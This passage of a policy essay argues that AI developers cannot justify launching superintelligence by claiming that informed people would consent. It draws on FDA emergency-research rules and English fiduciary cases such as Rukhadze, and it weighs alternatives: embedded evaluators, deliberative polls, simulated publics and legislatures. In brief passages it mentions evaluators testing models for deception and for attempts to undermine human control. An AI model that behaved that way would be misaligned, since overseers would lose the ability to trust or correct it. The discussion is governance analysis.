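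In an emergency, doctors can give an unconscious patient a treatment that the profession already accepts without proof that she would agree. American law imposes much stricter conditions on researchers who want to test an unproven treatment on people who can't consent. Emergency care seems to support the argument for launching superintelligence, but research on unproven treatments is the better comparison because nobody has tried the technology.

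The rule is section 50.24 of the Food and Drug Administration's regulations, which dates from 1996. It applies to people in life-threatening situations for which existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. For example, it could apply to a trial of a new drug for cardiac arrest, which doctors must give within minutes. The researchers' careers or finances often depend on the result, so the regulation doesn't leave the decision to them.

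Before a study can use the exception to informed consent, an independent ethics board must find that patients can't consent because of their condition, that treatment has to start before anyone could reach their representatives, and that there is no reasonable way to identify likely patients in advance and ask them. Earlier evidence must support the view that the treatment could directly benefit the patients themselves, and the risks must be reasonable compared with those of the condition and the standard treatment. The study must also be impractical to carry out without the exception.

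During the time available for treatment, the researchers must try to reach the patient's representative and ask for consent. If they can't, they must try to reach a relative and ask whether he objects. They also have to tell the patient or her representative about the study as soon as they can, and explain that she may leave it. A doctor who is not involved in the study has to agree with the ethics board's decision, and an independent committee monitors the results.

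Before the study begins, the researchers must consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and publicly disclose its plans, risks and expected benefits. They must publish the results afterwards. The ethics board can change or reject a study because of what people say, but consultation doesn't count as consent, and a community has no formal veto. Some studies have let people opt out in advance by wearing a bracelet.

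These safeguards have not prevented controversy. In the 2000s, Northfield Laboratories tested a blood substitute on badly injured patients under the exception. Critics accepted that ambulances carried no blood, but objected that the study continued after patients reached hospitals, where blood was available. There, the main reason for using an unproven product without consent no longer applied.

Launching superintelligence would fail the regulation's first test, because researchers could ask most of the people at risk for their consent. A claim that there is no time to ask would be hard to defend unless a rival were within hours of launching. People also could not opt out by wearing a bracelet, or withdraw after the launch.

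### What carries over to AI

Medicine's burden of proof applies most directly to AI risk. Anyone who proposes a potentially fatal and irreversible act for someone else has to prove that that person would want it. By this standard, a developer who relies on hypothetical consent should present strong evidence for it, and people who object don't have to prove that everyone would refuse.

Bostrom points out that people go on dying while the world waits for superintelligence, whereas a feeding tube kept Cruzan alive while her parents looked for more evidence. Those deaths are irreversible too, so the argument from irreversibility is weaker for AI than it was for Cruzan. It still has some force, because the survivors of a delay can decide to launch, while extinction would leave nobody to decide anything. *Matter of Conroy* also advises surrogates who are unsure to err towards preserving life, but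 people disagree about which choice on AI would preserve more life.

In California, a patient's treating doctor usually can't be her surrogate but can testify about her illness. AI developers could similarly be disqualified from judging what people would accept, but still supply test results and explain how their systems work. The independent reviewers who make that judgment would need access to this evidence, the power to refuse a launch, and someone assigned to argue against it.

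The comparison fails at the first step of substituted judgment because the public has the capacity to decide. Most people know little about AI, but that does not mean they lack capacity. A doctor whose patient knows nothing about her illness has to explain it to her, and if she understands the explanation, she has the right to make a choice the doctor considers foolish. Young children and some adults do lack capacity, but their parents or guardians would normally decide for them, and a developer has no right to take that role.

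Substituted judgment also has no method for combining the different answers that people exposed to AI risk would give. Rose Wendland had to show what one man would have wanted, and a court could have acted on that without affecting anyone else's treatment.

Most people have left no record of their wishes about superintelligence. A few have said something in passing, as Cruzan did to her housemate, often without considering the actual choice. When courts lack clear evidence of a patient's wishes, they turn to her best interests or keep her alive, and they don't assume that she would have agreed to stop treatment. But some people have left a clear record about superintelligence. A woman who has campaigned for years to ban it has given better evidence of her wishes than Cruzan, Conroy or Wendland did, and she can still tell us what she wants.

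## Why trust law rejects "they would have agreed"

Trustees and company directors can usually ask the people they act for before they profit from their role. Some don't ask, and when the profit is discovered, they argue that those people would have agreed. English courts don't accept this as a defence. In the UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze and others (Appellants) v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another (Respondents)* (2025), three men facing a $134 million bill asked seven judges to change the law, and all seven refused.

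A fiduciary is someone legally bound to act loyally for another, the principal. Trustees are fiduciaries for the people who benefit from the trust, and directors for their company. The judge Peter Millett gave the standard English definition of a fiduciary as someone who has undertaken to act for another in a particular matter, in circumstances that create a relationship of trust and confidence. The principal is entitled to the fiduciary's "single-minded loyalty", which is protected by two rules.

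### The two rules

The no-conflict rule forbids a fiduciary to take a position where his own interest may conflict with his duty. The legal scholar David Wilde gives an early example in *Causation and the fiduciary ‘No Profit’ rule* (2025). A railway company agreed to buy iron chairs, the brackets that hold rails in place, from a firm in which the company's chairman was a partner. His duty as chairman was to seek a low price, but as a partner he stood to profit from a high one. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the firm could not enforce the contract. To escape such a deal, a principal doesn't have to prove that the conflict affected anyone's judgment, which would often be impossible to prove.

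Under the no-profit rule, a fiduciary must hand over any profit he makes from his position unless the principal gave fully informed consent to his keeping it. A director of a car company may keep what he wins betting on horses in his spare time, but a director of a racing stable who bets using what he learned at work must hand over his winnings unless the company agrees otherwise. It isn't enough that the principal knew about the profit and said nothing.

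Lawyers often trace the no-profit rule to *Keech v Sandford* (1726). A trustee held the lease of a market's profits for a child. Before the lease expired, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The Lord Chancellor made him give the child the lease and the profits. He found no fraud, and admitted it might "seem hard" that the trustee was the only person who could not have the lease. But he reasoned that a trustee who could take a lease after such a refusal might not try hard to renew it for the child.

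### Honest fiduciaries who still had to pay

In *Regal (Hastings) Ltd v Gulliver* (1942), a company that owned a cinema wanted to lease two more through a subsidiary. The landlord insisted that either the directors personally guarantee the rent or the subsidiary have £5,000 of capital. The directors refused to give guarantees and concluded that the company could afford to invest only £2,000, so they and some others bought the subsidiary's remaining shares. They later sold their shares at a profit of about £2.80 on each £1.

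The company, by then under new owners, sued its former directors for that profit and won. The House of Lords thought it didn't matter that the directors had acted honestly or that the company could not have bought the shares itself. Lord Russell remarked that the directors could have protected themselves by getting the shareholders' approval. They seem to have held most of the company's shares themselves, so they would almost certainly have won a vote, but they lost their profits because they never called one.

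In *Boardman v Phipps*, from the 1960s, the courts treated the fiduciary even more harshly. Boardman was the solicitor to a family trust that owned a minority of the shares in a badly run textile company. While acting for the trust, he learned that the company's assets were worth far more than its share price suggested. The trust had neither the power nor the money to buy more shares, and its professional trustee said he would not consider it under any circumstances. So Boardman and one of the trust's beneficiaries bought nearly all the other shares with their own money. They took control and sold parts of the business, and every shareholder gained, including the trust.

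Another beneficiary, with a 5/18 interest in the trust, sued for his share of the two men's profit and won in the House of Lords by three votes to two. Two of the three trustees had agreed to the purchases, and Lord Leggatt, one of the judges in the 2025 case, thinks it highly likely that the third would have given her informed consent if Boardman had sought it. But Boardman had not obtained the trustees' fully informed consent, and a good guess about what they would have said could not replace it.

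### The diverted opportunity

The defendants in *Rukhadze* had behaved much worse. When the Georgian billionaire Arkadi Patarkatsishvili died in February 2008, his assets were scattered around the world and often hidden, and the people claiming them included several governments. Eugene Jaffe's firm, Salford Capital Partners, began recovering and defending the assets for Patarkatsishvili's family while it negotiated a fee. Irakli Rukhadze, Igor Alexeev and Ben Marson did much of the work, and their roles made them fiduciaries of Salford or a related partnership.

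The three fell out with Jaffe and decided to take the business for themselves. Before leaving in May 2011, they spoke badly of Jaffe and Salford to the family. They carried on with the recovery work and in October 2012 signed their own contract for it, which included a large payment if the family's net recoveries passed $500 million. The recoveries passed that amount in 2016. The trial judge put the defendants' net profit at $179 million, let them keep 25% for their work and skill, and ordered them to pay the other $134 million to the successors of the firms they had left.

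On appeal, they asked for a "but for" test, under which they would owe only the profits they would not have made without breaching their duty. Courts already use this test for losses. If a motorist doing 40 mph in a 30 mph zone hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the same injury would have happened at 30.

The defendants first argued that they owed nothing, because they could have resigned earlier, without any plotting, and won the same contract. Failing that, they argued that they owed only half, because the trial judge had found that the two sides would most likely have agreed to split the profits equally if nobody had broken any duty. They also said that under their test the directors in *Regal* and the solicitor in *Boardman* would not have been liable, since their principals would have consented if asked.

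### Why all seven judges refused

Lord Briggs wrote the main judgment, and three other judges agreed with him. He starts from the principle that a profit a fiduciary makes from his position belongs to the principal from the moment it arrives, much as repayment of a loan belongs to the lender. It still belongs to the principal even if the principal might have let the fiduciary have it.

He also thinks the rule exists to deal with temptation. A fiduciary who knows he will almost certainly lose the profit has a strong reason to ask the principal first, or to resign and wait until he can do business without using what he learned in the job. Under the proposed test, he could take the money and argue later about what the principal would have said. Principals would hesitate to pay for a lawsuit that depended on hypothetical events the fiduciary probably knew more about than they did. Lord Briggs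 doubts the defendants' suggestion that public embarrassment would be enough of a deterrent, partly because many such disputes go to private arbitration.

Lord Leggatt reached the same result by different reasoning. He believes the "but for" test is already part of the law, but that the defendants misapplied it. The test should compare what happened with what would have happened if only the wrongful conduct were changed. The three men were allowed to resign but not to take the opportunity, and without taking it they would have made none of the money. The wrong was using something that belonged to someone else, rather than failing to ask for permission, and such use becomes lawful "only by actual and not by hypothetical consent". This resembles Enoch's point about sovereignty, since the opportunity was the firm's to give away.

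Lord Leggatt also rejects deterrence as a reason for taking away fiduciaries' profits. If judges wanted to deter fiduciaries, he asks, why not take three times the profit? So the case against treating hypothetical consent as permission doesn't depend on whether strict rules deter anyone.

The UK Supreme Court's summary sets out the other two opinions, by Lord Burrows and Lady Rose. Lord Burrows treated the payment as a remedy for a wrong, whereas Lord Briggs saw it as enforcing a duty that exists in its own right. Lord Burrows still thought there were good reasons of principle and policy for ignoring profits that the fiduciary might have made lawfully. Lady Rose pointed out that Parliament had recently put directors' duties into the Companies Act 2006 without softening them. She left any reconsideration to Parliament because the proposed change would have far-reaching effects.

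### When a court knows what they would have said

A fiduciary can lose his profit even when there is good evidence of what the principal would have agreed to. In *Murad v Al-Saraj* (2005), two sisters bought a hotel with its manager, who told them he was putting in £500,000 in cash. In fact, £369,000 of this was a secret commission from the seller. The trial judge found that if he had told the truth, the sisters would still have bought the hotel with him but would have given him a smaller share of the profits. The Court of Appeal, by two votes to one, still made him hand over his entire profit. According to Wilde, its reasons included deterrence and the difficulty of establishing what might have happened, since often only the fiduciary knows the relevant facts.

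Lord Leggatt thinks the result in *Murad* was irrational and that the manager probably owed only the commission. Even so, he considers it irrelevant whether the sisters would have let the manager keep the commission if they had known about it.

The finding about what the sisters would have done could have mattered if they had claimed compensation for their loss instead. Their loss was the difference between the share they received and the larger one they would have negotiated. Courts do ask what a fully informed person would have done when they measure harm. *Equitable compensation for a fiduciary’s non-disclosure and hypothetical courses of events* favours the approach of Canadian and New Zealand courts, which presume that telling the principal the truth would have made a difference unless someone shows otherwise, so a fiduciary who hid the facts can't simply assume that the principal would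 have gone ahead.

### Whether the rule is too harsh

Scholars have criticized *Regal* and *Boardman* for decades. The American law professor John Langbein objected that, under these cases, trustees should not create value for their beneficiaries if the trustees might benefit too. Lord Leggatt has some sympathy with this criticism and would seriously consider softening the rule for a fiduciary who acted honestly and in the principal's interests, and whose own investment was the only way to make the principal a profit. The defendants in *Rukhadze* met none of these conditions.

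The allowance for work and skill makes the rule less harsh. In *Rukhadze* it was 25% of the profits, or about $45 million. But judges set the allowance at their discretion, and the 25% did not come from any calculation. Lord Briggs thinks this uncertainty helps, because a fiduciary can't count on keeping anything. *Accounting for Profits* (2025), a note in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, finds his argument unconvincing and calls the basis of the allowance opaque. Lord Burrows would not ordinarily give an allowance to a fiduciary who broke their duty deliberately or cynically.

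Wilde's main complaint is that the majority focused on whether the defendants could have made the money lawfully, which he thinks has little to do with "but for" causation. As he points out, someone who bruises a partner can't deny causing the bruise by saying that the partner would have consented if asked. The claim to keep half was different, because it concerned what would probably have happened without the breach. Wilde argues that the judges never properly considered this claim, and that Lord Leggatt's comparison was incomplete because the defendants could still have negotiated for the firm's consent after resigning. On this view they should arguably have kept 50% and received no allowance, and would still have lost about $90 million. Wilde also criticizes Lord Briggs's test of whether a profit is sufficiently connected with the fiduciary's position as too vague to guide anyone.

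Other lawyers think the court got it right. In *Rukhadze*, a message to a legal mailing list on the day of the judgment, Stevens (2025) called the result "clearly right" and preferred Lord Briggs's analysis. *Accounting for Profits* defends the strict approach because it encourages fiduciaries to disclose everything and actually obtain consent. A fiduciary usually has more power than the principal, and often more information, so a principal who has to argue about hypothetical consent starts at a disadvantage.

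Wilde's criticism would not help a developer much even if it is correct. He doesn't defend the argument that a principal would have said yes if asked. The defendants' claim to half the profits rested on a deal the two sides had discussed for a long time before they fell out, whereas no developer has been negotiating with the public over how much risk people will accept.

### Developers are not the public's trustees

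The law doesn't generally treat AI developers as fiduciaries of the people their systems might harm. Lord Briggs stresses that a fiduciary takes on the duty of loyalty voluntarily. A developer may say it wants to benefit humanity, but a court would be unlikely to read this as an undertaking to act for each member of the public. A developer's directors do owe loyalty to their company, which may give them a further reason to launch.

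Miller, in *Justifying Fiduciary Duties*, lists the familiar fiduciary relationships, such as lawyer and client, doctor and patient, and parent and child, and says it is uncertain what makes them all fiduciary. Galoob and Leib (2018), in *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out*, define a fiduciary as someone with a certain kind of discretion, power or authority over another person's interests, which leaves that person vulnerable. A company able to launch superintelligence would have enormous power over everyone's interests. But power alone may not make the company a fiduciary, since the owner of a chemical plant has power over the people downwind and isn't considered their trustee.

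The no-profit rule is also about who keeps money, not whether anyone may impose a risk. The directors in *Regal* put nobody in danger. A developer that gave away all its earnings would still be exposing people to a possible catastrophe without their consent, and if it happened, nobody would be left to sue the developer.

Taking away profits could still make a developer's judgment more like other people's. In the earlier example, a launch that would add 20 years to everyone's life was worth a risk of up to 33% to most people, but 78% to a developer whose own life would also become three times as good. If he had to give up all of that extra gain, his threshold would fall to 33% as well. If he could keep a quarter of it, as in *Rukhadze*, his life would become 1.5 times as good and his threshold would be 1 − 40/(1.5 × 60), or about 56%. This assumes that a quarter of the money brings a quarter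 of the improvement, and that the gain is all money, with none of it coming from the fame of having built the first superintelligence, which no court can confiscate.

Money is also easier to divide than a decision about a launch. The judges in *Boardman* could give one beneficiary his 5/18 of the profit without deciding anything for the others, but a decision not to buy the shares would have affected all of them.

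The reasoning about evidence applies better to AI developers. A developer chooses which safety tests to run, sees the results first and decides how much to publish. It can also fund and write the surveys that ask people what they would accept. If it then announces that informed people would agree, outsiders can't easily check, because the developer holds the information they would need. The experiments on self-serving judgment suggest that the developer could be sincere and still be wrong. Medicine deals with surrogates who have a personal stake by adding reviewers and demanding proof. In trust law, however, even strong proof that the principal would have consented is no defence for a fiduciary who has kept a profit. He gains nothing by collecting favourable evidence about what the principal would have said, so he has a strong reason to disclose the facts and ask.

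A similar rule for AI would give no weight to a developer's own account of what people would accept, though the developer could still publish its evidence and argue for a launch. The rule is harder to defend if nobody can obtain consent from billions of people. The trustee in *Keech* was supposed to let the lease run out, and the child would have lost nothing because the landlord had already turned him down. If Bostrom is right about the benefits of superintelligence, a great many people could die without it. This is a serious argument against requiring everyone's actual consent, but it doesn't make the developer's guess about what they would say any more reliable.

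## Who could judge instead of the developer

English courts ignore a fiduciary's guess about what the principal would have said. If the public also ignored a developer's guess about what informed people would accept, someone else would have to supply the informed person's beliefs, attitude to risk and values. Most candidates can supply only some of these, and several depend on information that developers control.

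| Who judges | Source of beliefs | Source of risk attitude and values | Who controls the information | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent assessors | Tests and internal documents | None | The developer | Narrow access, redactions |
| Citizens' panel | A briefing and expert witnesses | The participants | Whoever writes the briefing | A slanted briefing |
| Statistical model of informed opinion | Well-informed survey respondents | The same respondents | Whoever writes the survey | Well-informed people differ in other ways |
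| Simulated public | A language model and its prompt | The model's imitation of people | Whoever builds the model | Nobody can check it without asking real people |
| Legislature or regulator | Experts and companies | Voters, indirectly | Mostly the developer | Political interests |
| Developers acting together | Their own research | Their own | The developers | A shared stake |

### Outside assessors

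Some developers already let outsiders check their beliefs about danger. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them. Its stated reason is that some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

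OpenAI followed on November 16, naming four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because a developer's most capable models are often unreleased. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

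Apollo Research has a larger project, described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which a team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control. Under the publication terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

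In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organizations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. OpenAI also set some of the agenda itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company published four areas and seven principles for assessors in September, including time to fix problems before publication.

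Even limited access can produce findings that a developer would not have published on its own. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Redactions can make such findings hard to check. METR also investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters to anyone estimating how much time is left for safety research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know that they are relying on METR's judgment.

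Ajeya Cotra, who helped write an earlier METR report, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is premature to talk of "verifying" developers' safety claims. The claims are too imprecise to verify, she says, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control. She wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views and notice if a developer has picked a friendly evaluator.

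### What assessors can't find in the evidence

Suppose assessors had unlimited access and proved that a launch carried exactly a 10% risk of killing everyone. Someone with a γ of 0.9 in the earlier examples would accept that risk if success brought 1,400 years of life, but not if it brought 60. The woman who objects on principle to creating a mind that could rule over people would refuse in both cases, and no test of an AI system could show how many people share her objection.

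Even the word "low" in METR's review involves a judgment that the evidence can't settle. Two people who agree that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe may disagree about whether that is low. An assessor who decides for them acts as their proxy and may project his own caution onto them. People who make a career of looking for dangers in AI are probably more worried about it than most.

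Cotra points out that outside scientists would suffer from a catastrophe but would gain much less than company employees from moving faster. She expects standards written with their help to strike a very different balance between safety and speed. Involving outside scientists would reduce one source of bias, but their values and attitudes to risk may still differ from the public's.

### Informing people and then asking them

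A more direct way to find out what informed people think is to inform some people. James Fishkin, who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed a method for this called deliberative polling:

1. Organizers draw a random sample of the population and ask its members for their views.
2. They give the participants a briefing that outside reviewers have checked for accuracy and balance.
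3. The participants discuss the issue in small groups and question experts who hold different views.
4. They answer the original questions again.
5. The organizers compare the answers with those of a control group that did not take part.

The control group matters because opinion may change for reasons other than deliberation, such as a scandal in the news. If support for a policy rises from 40% to 52% among participants and from 41% to 45% in the control group, the best estimate of deliberation's effect is 12 − 4 = 8 percentage points.

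In November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran an online deliberative poll on AI agents, systems that can plan and act for their users. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the 503 participants, from the United States and India, favoured using agents for low-risk tasks. They were wary of medical and financial uses but open to them with safeguards, such as requiring the agent to get approval before completing an action.

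The participants therefore said yes only on certain conditions, which an argument about hypothetical consent can easily leave out. An informed person might accept a launch only after independent tests, or only if every country shared in the new medicine. A proxy who reports just that the person "would accept the risk" omits those conditions.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held another poll in October 2025 about proposals in a Colorado law on AI systems that make decisions about people, for example in hiring, healthcare and housing. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. If the participant groups were perfectly random samples, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about seven points for the national group and about 14 for Colorado.

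Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page summarizes a controlled experiment in which participants became more supportive of using AI in decision processes after learning about concrete uses. The participants were not considering a gamble with everyone's lives, and learning more about such a gamble might make them less willing to take it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for a developer's claim that informed people would be on its side.

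### Who writes the briefing

The organizers of the poll on AI agents had six corporate partners, including Meta and Microsoft. Academics and nonprofits vetted the briefing, a sensible protection against corporate influence. Some of these reviewers also answered participants' questions, so any blind spots they had could have affected both the briefing and the discussion.

A balanced briefing on superintelligence would be much harder to write. The organizers would have to choose between the median and the mean of expert surveys, which were 5% and 16.2% in the 2023 survey. They would also have to decide which options to mention. In the earlier example, the possibility of a safer launch in ten years cut the threshold from 97% to about 29%. An organizer could therefore get a yes by leaving out the possibility of delay, without writing anything false.

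One remedy is to have supporters and opponents of a launch each write their own case, then publish both along with every fact they agree on. Organizers could also test for bias by giving different briefings to randomly chosen groups. If 60% of people accept a launch after reading one version and 40% accept it after reading another, the result depends heavily on who wrote the briefing. If the answers are similar, organizers have much better evidence of what informed people think.

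### A hundred people and several months

Greenblatt's panel of 100 randomly chosen people would study the dangers and benefits of faster AI progress for several months, which is far more thorough than a weekend of discussion. But Barnett objected that several months is "not nearly enough time" for most people to understand such complex issues. He compared the panel with vaccine policy, where he thinks we should trust people with PhDs over people who have spent a few months reading about vaccines online.

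This is a reasonable objection to letting the panel estimate the danger. But a PhD in immunology helps someone predict side effects without giving her special authority over how many side effects other people should tolerate. The panel could take its beliefs from experts and still use its own values and attitude to risk. More time would not necessarily produce agreement about the danger, since people who have studied AI for decades still disagree.

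The objection also creates a problem for developers. If several months of full-time study don't make someone informed, hardly anyone outside the field is informed, so nobody has much evidence about what ordinary people would say if they were. A developer who claims to know is extrapolating from specialists, whose values and attitudes to risk may be unusual.

Barnett also objected that people think about what is good for society differently from how they think about their own lives. A woman might badly want a cure for her illness but tell the panel that AI should slow down, because she thinks that is the responsible answer. Barnett is mainly interested in her preferences about her own life, so he thinks the panel would answer the wrong question. The organizers could reduce this problem by asking panelists separately about society and about their own lives. But if she sincerely says she does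 not accept the risk, she has not consented to it, even if she wants a cure.

He also predicted that the panel would largely defer to experts, in which case the choice of experts might matter more than the choice of panellists. The panel's size is a smaller problem. If 60 of its 100 members accepted a launch, the margin of error would be about ten points, so the result would barely show that a majority of the public would agree after the same process. It would also show that a large minority would probably refuse, and Buchak would then not allow a proxy to take the risk for a stranger.

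### Estimating informed opinion from a survey

Political scientists have tried to estimate what an informed public would think without teaching anyone anything. The method has four steps:

1. Measure how much each person in a survey knows about politics.
2. Estimate how answers vary with knowledge among people of the same age, sex, income, religion and so on.
3. Predict how each person would answer with the highest knowledge score and everything else unchanged.
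4. Average the predictions over the whole population.

Larry Bartels (1996), in *Uninformed Votes*, applied this method to six American presidential elections. He estimated that being fully informed would have changed a voter's chance of choosing a given candidate by about ten percentage points on average. Many, but not all, of these differences cancelled out across the electorate. Sitting presidents did almost five points better, and Democratic candidates almost two points better, than he estimated they would have with fully informed voters. Scott Althaus (2003), in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, used a similar method on policy questions and found that the estimated opinions of an informed public often differed from those people gave in surveys.

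An invented example shows what the method adds to a survey of well-informed people. Suppose half the population is rich and half is poor.

| | Rich half | Poor half |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are well informed | 40% | 10% |
| Well-informed people who accept the risk | 60% | 20% |
| Other people who accept the risk | 50% | 40% |

In an ordinary poll, 46% of the public would accept the risk. Among well-informed people, 52% would accept it, but four out of five well-informed people are rich. If everyone answered as the well-informed members of their own half, rich or poor, do, only 40% would accept it. A developer who asked knowledgeable people would find a majority in favour, even though most of an informed public would refuse.

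The method assumes that if a poor woman learned more, she would come to think like poor people who already know a lot. But those people may know a lot because they were already interested in AI or afraid of it, and the model can't correct for differences the survey did not measure. Two women of the same age, income and religion can also have very different attitudes to risk.

"Fully informed" here means having the top score on some measure of knowledge. Bartels used interviewers' ratings of how much respondents knew, and other researchers use short quizzes about politics. For AI, whoever writes the quiz might be able to make the informed public more or less cautious by changing the questions. In Field's survey, people who knew more about AI safety tended to worry more, while people who knew more about ordinary machine learning tended to worry slightly less. A high score also wouldn't mean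 that someone could imagine living for 1,400 years.

### Simulated publics

A language model could imitate the public more cheaply. Someone would describe to it thousands of imaginary people with the same mix of ages, incomes and beliefs as the real population, then brief each of them and ask whether they accept the risk. Bioethicists have proposed predictors of individual patients' preferences, and this would extend the idea to the whole population.

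In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) propose that AI agents deliberate with one another on behalf of real users, which is closer to representation. They argue that deliberation takes more time and attention than most people can give. Using these agents is much better than inventing a person if users can read and correct what their agents said. But an agent that has learned a user's views on parks and taxes may have to guess her views on extinction.

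Some people might welcome such help. In a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, 36.6% of 1,103 participants in 69 countries agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. The sample was not nationally representative, and agreeing with that statement is very different from authorizing an AI to accept a risk of death for you. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) argues that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI.

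If a developer builds the simulation, the original problem returns, because the developer chooses the training data, the descriptions of the imaginary people and the briefing, and can run the simulation as often as it likes. Suppose small changes to the wording make the level of support vary randomly around 45%, with a standard deviation of five points. A developer who tried 20 versions could expect the highest to be about 54%. An honest researcher who expects people to agree will find agreement plausible, and might introduce the same bias by adjusting the wording until the answers look plausible.

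Publishing every version of the simulation would help, and so would having someone other than the developer build it. But checking its answers would still require informing some real people and comparing their answers with the simulation's. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* proposes a similar test for chatbots, which is whether a chatbot changes a user's views in much the same way as a deliberative poll on the same topic would. A simulation that had passed many such tests on other subjects might be a useful rough guide to what informed people would consent to on AI risk, but it could not consent for them.

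### Legislatures and regulators

A legislature can decide whether to allow a launch without claiming to know what informed people would consent to, and voters can remove its members if they dislike the decision. This gives people some of the say that Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can't provide, even if few voters know much about AI.

Legislators have stakes of their own, though. They may want tax revenue from a successful industry, donations from its owners or an advantage over a rival country, and they may care more about the next election than about a danger ten years away. They might also err in the opposite direction and ban a valuable technology because a frightening story went viral. Each national legislature also represents only a small part of the world's population, while a launch would put everyone at risk.

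Legislators also depend on developers for evidence. On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report on its research. Anthropic refused on December 4. Writing for the company, White (2026) said that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, but acknowledged that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that the company's reasons for not publishing the material did not justify keeping it from the committee, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

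Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is genuine, and Byrne's request for a confidential copy seems a reasonable way to address it. A regulator with legal powers could demand the copy. Anthropic has compared METR's staff with the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners work for public authorities that can demand documents, while METR's staff need Anthropic's permission to be there. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The company knows a lot about what evaluators need, but it would also be helping to design its own supervision.

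### Limits agreed among the developers

Developers could also agree to restrain one another. In September 2026, Amodei publicly called for companies to "pace the frontier", as White reminded Byrne in Anthropic's letter. A few days before the letter, Amodei published an essay outlining five principles for AI safety legislation. One was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. A legislature would have to enact these principles, but it would be starting from a developer's proposal. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have each reported slowing some training to improve safety. She thinks lasting safety will probably require shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally.

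Any agreed limit needs a yardstick, so that others can tell whether a company has kept to it. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives some probability p to the word that actually comes next. Perplexity is

exp(−average of ln p),

so a model that gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and a better one that gives each a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10. Researchers can calculate it cheaply, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how clever an answer is. Mowshowitz called it an "excellent sign" when OpenAI released data on its models' perplexity over time.

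Perplexity doesn't measure everything that makes a model capable, though. Companies also use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful results. This can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a limit on perplexity alone might push companies towards this kind of training.

Developers are well placed to suggest ways to measure what AI can do, because outsiders lack much of the data. But someone must also decide where to set each limit and which safeguards are adequate, and those decisions depend on how much risk people are willing to take. If the companies make those decisions among themselves, they are still deciding on everyone else's behalf, and negotiating with each other won't offset an interest they all share.

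An agreement could still make developers' own incentives less dangerous. In the earlier example, the developer's threshold was 76% if waiting meant losing the race to a rival. If it didn't, the threshold was about 30%, almost the same as everyone else's. An agreement that held back every serious competitor would remove most of that difference, but one that a competitor could evade by gaming the yardstick would not.
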